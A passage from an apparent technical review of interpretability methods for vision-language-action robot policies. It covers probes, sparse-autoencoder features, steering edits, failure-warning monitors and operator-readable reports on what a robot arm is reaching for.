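where $A$ is the accuracy of a probe on the given inputs. For an object label, $b$ should include the instruction. For graspability it should include the camera image and the output of the visual encoder, and for a next grasp the hand's position, its path so far and the planned movement. An untrained copy of the network is another cheap baseline. When Ahmed and colleagues trained an SAE on an untrained OpenVLA, none of its features earned a name.

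The last control is to leave some objects and bodies out of the probe's training data. A probe for "the requested thing is here" should work on a grocery it was not trained on. A probe for "milk" has no label for a new grocery, which limits its use for monitoring a robot in a kitchen. Similarly, a graspability probe trained with one gripper should be accurate with another that the policy can use.

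### Judging edits by what the robot does

A probe that passes these controls still needs to be tested with an intervention, because the policy may not use the information the probe reads. The researcher should judge the intervention by closed-loop rollouts, full runs in which the policy acts, receives a new observation and acts again. A change in one predicted movement may disappear when the policy receives a new image, or it may build up over many movements.

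The rival descriptions should predict different results for the same edit. For example, a researcher could move the milk carton, then edit the robot's internal activity to represent "milk" when the instruction names the ketchup. The arm should fetch the milk from its new place if the edit selects an object, but go to the milk's old place if the edit selects a remembered place or a stored movement.

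*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* reports an experiment close to this. The instruction was to put one object, such as an apple, in a basket, and the researchers edited a few features at the noun token to redirect the policy to another object, such as a banana. They placed the objects and the basket at random in each of 60 trials. With the better method, the arm went for the substituted object every time and put it in the basket in 93.3 percent of trials. These results are much better evidence for a goal than Grant and colleagues' edits, which restored a task in its original scene, because the arm had to find the object and the basket in new places and the edit had to override the instruction.

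The experiment is also the best evidence so far for object categories, at least at the noun token. Its intervention may be little more than the internal equivalent of changing a word. But a policy that responds by finding and delivering the right object is using the word to choose an outcome, which many VLAs fail to do.

Edits that only reduce success are much harder to interpret, because a drop could mean that the edit removed the goal or that it made the arm clumsy. Jin and colleagues suppressed a selected SAE feature in π0.5's action expert and compared the effect with that of equally large changes in other directions. Suppressing the feature lowered success from 99 to 77 percent, but a change along a direction found by principal component analysis lowered it to 79.5 percent, and a change along a random direction lowered it to 89 percent. The expert's last layer is sensitive to disturbance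 in general, so researchers need controls of the same size and should prefer edits that redirect the arm over edits that stop it.

Steering along a direction that predicts a decision can even make that decision less likely. Ahmed and colleagues held individual features at a high value during rollouts. In OpenVLA, the arm moved as the feature's name suggested for twelve of fourteen concepts. For these twelve, the share of steps in the named direction was at most 0.25 without the edit and at least 0.92 with it. In π0.5, the feature for moving in the positive $x$ direction lowered the share of such steps from 0.36 to 0.06, while random features gave 0.48. The same reversal occurred for directions from ordinary supervised probes. The reversed features were named correctly in the sense that they were active before the movement, but their names did not predict the effect of steering.

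### Probes for what an action would do

A label for the next grasp covers only the action the arm takes, whereas an affordance also concerns actions it doesn't take. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, designed a probe for such cases. Let $x$ be the state of the world, $u$ a candidate action and $F_u(x)$ the state that results from carrying it out. Let $\psi$ be some quantity of interest, such as a mug's height. The probe should satisfy

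$$\psi\big(F_u(x)\big) = \langle \lambda(x), \gamma(u)\rangle,$$

where $\lambda(x)$ is the network's activity and the angle brackets stand for a weighted sum. In an ordinary linear probe the weights are fixed. Here the weights $\gamma(u)$ depend on the action, so the same activity gives a different prediction for each thing the robot might do. The researchers compute $\gamma(u)$ from the action's "signature", a list of integrals that record how far each component of the movement goes and in what order the components occur.

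This comes close to the definition of an affordance as an action that produces an effect with a high enough probability. If $\psi$ is the mug's height, we can pick a threshold, such as five centimetres above the table, and use the probe to predict which candidate actions would lift the mug past it. The probe's output is an action and an effect, and it would change if the hand were somewhere else, whereas an object probe would output "mug" in every case.

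Jeong and colleagues tested the idea on OpenVLA-OFT in a task with a white mug, a yellow-and-white mug and two plates. They recorded 788 states from 50 layouts. At 404 of these states, they reset the simulator and carried out 32 candidate actions, each a 0.4-second sequence of eight movements. They then compared probes on held-out episodes. The table gives $R^2$, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Quantity | Present value, ordinary probe | Value after the action, ordinary probe | Value after the action, action-conditioned probe |
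|---|---|---|---|
| White mug's height | 0.956 | 0.636 | 0.946 |
| Yellow-and-white mug's height | 0.965 | 0.620 | 0.959 |
| White mug's $x$ position | 0.777 | 0.671 | 0.767 |
| Yellow-and-white mug's $x$ position | 0.580 | 0.453 | 0.593 |

Probes given the action predicted the heights in the near future almost as well as those in the present. When predicting only the change in each mug's position, the action-conditioned probe scored 0.90 to 0.98. A simpler probe, which assumed that an action has the same effect in every state, scored 0.80 to 0.95. More flexible, nonlinear probes added at most about 0.03.

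Much of this success reflects the movement that the policy was about to make anyway. A probe that received no candidate action still scored 0.66 to 0.91 on the mugs' changes. The candidates were the policy's own action and 31 small variations on it, and the activity came from the last layer, which completely determines the policy's own action.

The remaining gain could come from the activity encoding which mug the gripper is holding. A held mug moves with the hand, while a mug on the table mostly stays put, so a probe that can multiply this information by the candidate movement would predict the changes well. That would also explain why letting the effect depend on the state helped with the mugs but not with the hand, which moves as commanded whatever it is holding. Whether a mug is held is relevant to action, but encoding it is weaker evidence of an affordance than a correct prediction about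 an object the robot hasn't touched. Candidate actions that differ more, such as reaching for the handle or for the rim, would make a better test, and so would a second gripper.

The steering results show why the probe can't be used on its own to control the robot. When Jeong and colleagues moved the model's activity along the ordinary probe's direction for "the white mug is near its plate", the mug ended up a median of 11.3 millimetres farther from the plate. The mug moved 11.9 millimetres nearer, as intended, when they combined the action-conditioned probe with a calculation of how changes in the model's activity affect its output. Across seven quantities, this combined direction worked steadily in 138 of 140 states.

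In closed-loop rollouts, steering changed the arm's path but not its target. After 2.4 seconds of steering towards the white mug, the hand was 9 centimetres from it, compared with 11.8 without steering and 20 when steered away. Steering towards the yellow-and-white mug brought the hand to 24.1 centimetres from that mug, compared with 26.9 without steering, but the arm was still heading for the white mug. A researcher can therefore read and change this model's representation of the distance to a mug, but that representation doesn't seem to determine which mug the arm goes for.

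### Finding a vocabulary in the robot's behaviour

All these methods need somebody to propose the concepts. Jin and colleagues instead let the robot's movements suggest them, in four steps:

1. They reduce the hand's path to a few keyframes, the smallest set of points such that straight lines between them stay close to the real path. A typical run in LIBERO has four to seven.
2. They group similar keyframes within each task, using the camera images, the state of the arm and gripper, and how far the run has progressed. A group counts as an event if it occurs in at least half of the task's runs. Typical events are approaching, grasping and releasing.
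3. They score every SAE feature by how well its activity around each event fits one of three shapes: a brief pulse, a step up or a step down.
4. They set the top features to zero, one at a time, and run the robot.

For comparison, they also ranked features by their average activity near events and over the whole task, and picked some at random. In OpenVLA, removing one of the top five features by event score reduced success by 19.2 points on average. Removing one of the features with the highest average activity reduced it by less than five points, and removing a random feature had no harmful effect. When a feature changes was evidently more informative than how active it is.

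Ranking features by event score didn't help in the same way with π0.5. Removing a single feature from the vision-language part changed success by less than three points, no matter how the researchers chose it. In the action expert, removing a top feature from any of the three rankings usually brought success close to zero, so the event score had no clear advantage there.

Even in OpenVLA, the important features seem to belong to actions that many tasks share. Removing a feature chosen for its role in one task reduced success in that task by 17.8 points and in a different task by 17.3. A feature for "grasping" would behave like this, but a feature for "fetching the milk" should matter mainly when the milk is the target.

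The method can also miss features that change how the robot acts. Amplifying two features in π0.5's action expert by 50% made the arm lift a bowl 6.1 and 7.2 centimetres higher without causing any failures. One of the two features came from the random sample. The rankings also depend on the particular SAE. When Jin and colleagues trained several SAEs from different random starting points, at most two of the top five features matched.

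Keyframes depend only on the hand's path, which is a more serious gap for the study of goals. If the policy switches from the milk to the ketchup and the two stand at the same place in different runs, the path has the same shape and the switch produces no keyframe. The grocery table contains many such pairs of runs, since every grocery appears at every place. The researchers acknowledge that the method would miss such a change or an object slipping in the gripper.

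The scoring is especially likely to miss intentions because it subtracts a feature's average activity around the event before comparing the feature with the three shapes. A feature that stays constant therefore scores zero. A feature for the intention to fetch the milk should stay constant from the start of the reach until the milk is in the basket, so it would score only if it switched on or off near a keyframe. A researcher could look for such a feature by adding events that don't depend on the arm, such as a new instruction or a moved object, and searching for features that change at one of these events and then stay at the new level.

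### Features with several dimensions and several effects

An ordinary SAE feature is one number along one direction, which suits "the gripper is holding something" better than "the hand is at this position". A position has several coordinates, so an SAE tends to divide the workspace among many features that each cover a small region. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* replaces each single number with a small block of numbers, usually three. An active block shows that its concept is present, and the values within the block show which version of it. Some blocks varied with the hand's position, the gripper's opening or the part of the robot in view.

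In the redirection experiment, editing an average of 2.3 blocks put the substituted object in the basket in 93.3 percent of trials, compared with 75 percent for editing an average of 2.5 ordinary features. The comparison slightly favours blocks, since 2.3 blocks contain about seven numbers. Ordinary features did better in another test, in which edits to the image tokens had to carry over to new scenes.

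One block in π0.5 was active when a grasp had failed and the robot was trying again. This state is interesting because noticing and correcting a failure is part of having a goal. The researchers used the block to find similar moments in the training data, which made up 1.38 percent of the tokens, and retrained the model without learning from them. When somebody closed the gripper before it had reached the object, the retrained policy took 12.93 seconds on average to reopen it, compared with 3.13 for the original. (The paper's text gives 14.25 and 1.89 seconds, so the size of the effect is unclear.) The retrained policy still succeeded at the ordinary task every time, so a test for goals that used only undisturbed runs would have missed the difference.

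Researchers usually name a feature by what makes it active, but they can also name it by what changes when they remove it. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, did this with the language model Gemma-2-2B. They removed the same feature in many contexts $c$ and recorded the change $\Delta^{(c)}$ in the model's scores for the next word. To find out whether the feature always pushes the same way, they averaged the agreement between every pair of contexts:

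$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq k}\cos\big(\Delta^{(i)}, \Delta^{(k)}\big).$$

Value-like features carry a fixed piece of information, such as a city's country, while pointer-like features help with an operation, such as copying an earlier word. Of 239 pointer-like features, only three always pushed in roughly the same direction. Value-like features had organised effects more often, but those effects usually spread over several directions. Removing nine pointer-like features together still cut accuracy on one task from 100 to 18.4 percent, while removing similar sets of other features left it at about 94 percent.

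A robot's target may well be pointer-like. Suppose, in another invented example, that removing a feature stops the arm from going to the milk, which is on the left in 18 scenes and on the right in 18 others. In table coordinates, the effects in the two sets of scenes point in opposite directions, and $C$ is about $-0.03$, as if the feature had no consistent effect. If we describe each change as "towards the milk" or "away from the milk", all 36 agree and $C$ is 1. We could therefore also compare vocabularies by computing the score in several frames of reference, which would use the feature's effects, whereas a probe uses only its activity.

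### Warnings of failure

Predicting failures is a practical test of whether a vocabulary captures what matters. Ahmed and colleagues fix a list of concepts in advance and divide it into states, such as "the bowl is grasped", and decisions, such as "the gripper will close next". Let $F$ be the set of moments when a feature is strongly active and $X$ the moments when a concept is true. They require high values of

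$$\text{precision} = \frac{|F\cap X|}{|F|} \qquad\text{and a minimum of}\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|F\cap X|}{|X|},$$

and they keep a name only if it passes again on new runs with a precision of at least 0.9. For OpenVLA, the new runs included a task that no part of the method had used. Neither single neurons, random directions nor shuffled labels produced any names that survived this test.

Probing for both states and decisions can explain a failure that neither would explain alone. If the gripper closes short of a bowl, an onlooker can't tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or closed the gripper too early. If the feature for "the gripper will close next" is active while the one for "the gripper is near the bowl" is not, it is more likely that the policy closed the gripper too early.

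A monitor built on the named features detected π0.5's failures in simulation about as well as one that used all the activity. It caught 99 percent of failures, compared with 95 percent for the other monitor, and raised false alarms in 3 percent of successful runs, compared with 6 percent. On a physical robot, neither monitor was clearly better than chance, partly because the operator ended failing runs after about two seconds.

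However, the decision concepts on the list cover the direction of the next movement and the gripper's command, but not the target. An arm that smoothly delivers the ketchup instead of the milk might show every sign of a successful run, so the monitor could miss the very failure that a goal probe should catch. Adding "the object at this place will be grasped next" to the list, and training on runs with the wrong target, would address this.

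### Can people read the answers?

Someone who asks what a robot is trying to get wants an answer like "the milk". Candidate actions, gripper widths or a point in a three-number block may describe the goal more accurately, but such a description is useless if nobody can understand it in time to stop the arm. This is the main practical objection to action-based vocabularies. By contrast, people can easily check an object label, as Bau and colleagues' experiments with raters show.

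Some action concepts, such as "the gripper will close next", are as plain as "milk", and anyone can check them against the next moment of a recording. But plain language doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. Ahmed and colleagues had a language model write a short note about each failure from the record of active concepts. The notes mostly agreed with the record, but they identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases. A mechanical rule did about as well with the same record, so the available concepts, rather than the wording, limited accuracy.

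A report with two levels could avoid having to choose. The first level contains what the probes read about action, such as where the gripper will close and what should happen afterwards. The second translates this into object names by checking what stands at that place, using the simulator or a separate object detector. Here are three invented runs in which the instruction names the milk:

| Probe reading | What stands there | Message to the operator |
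|---|---|---|
| Will close at place 4, then move to the basket | Milk | Going for the milk |
| Will close at place 2, then move to the basket | Ketchup | Going for the ketchup, although the instruction names the milk |
| Will close at place 1, then move to the basket | Nothing | Going for an empty spot where the milk used to stand |

A probe for the requested object would output "milk" in all three runs. The two-level report also separates the sources of error, because the operator can check the object detector without looking inside the network, and the researcher can check the probe without checking whether the carton really is milk. Since the name comes from the scene, the message doesn't imply that the policy has a concept of milk.

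The translation loses information, so the report should keep any detail of the action that could matter to the reader. "Going for the mug" would have been a true description of what π0.5 was doing when it put a finger in the coffee, but adding "by the rim" would have given somebody a reason to stop it.
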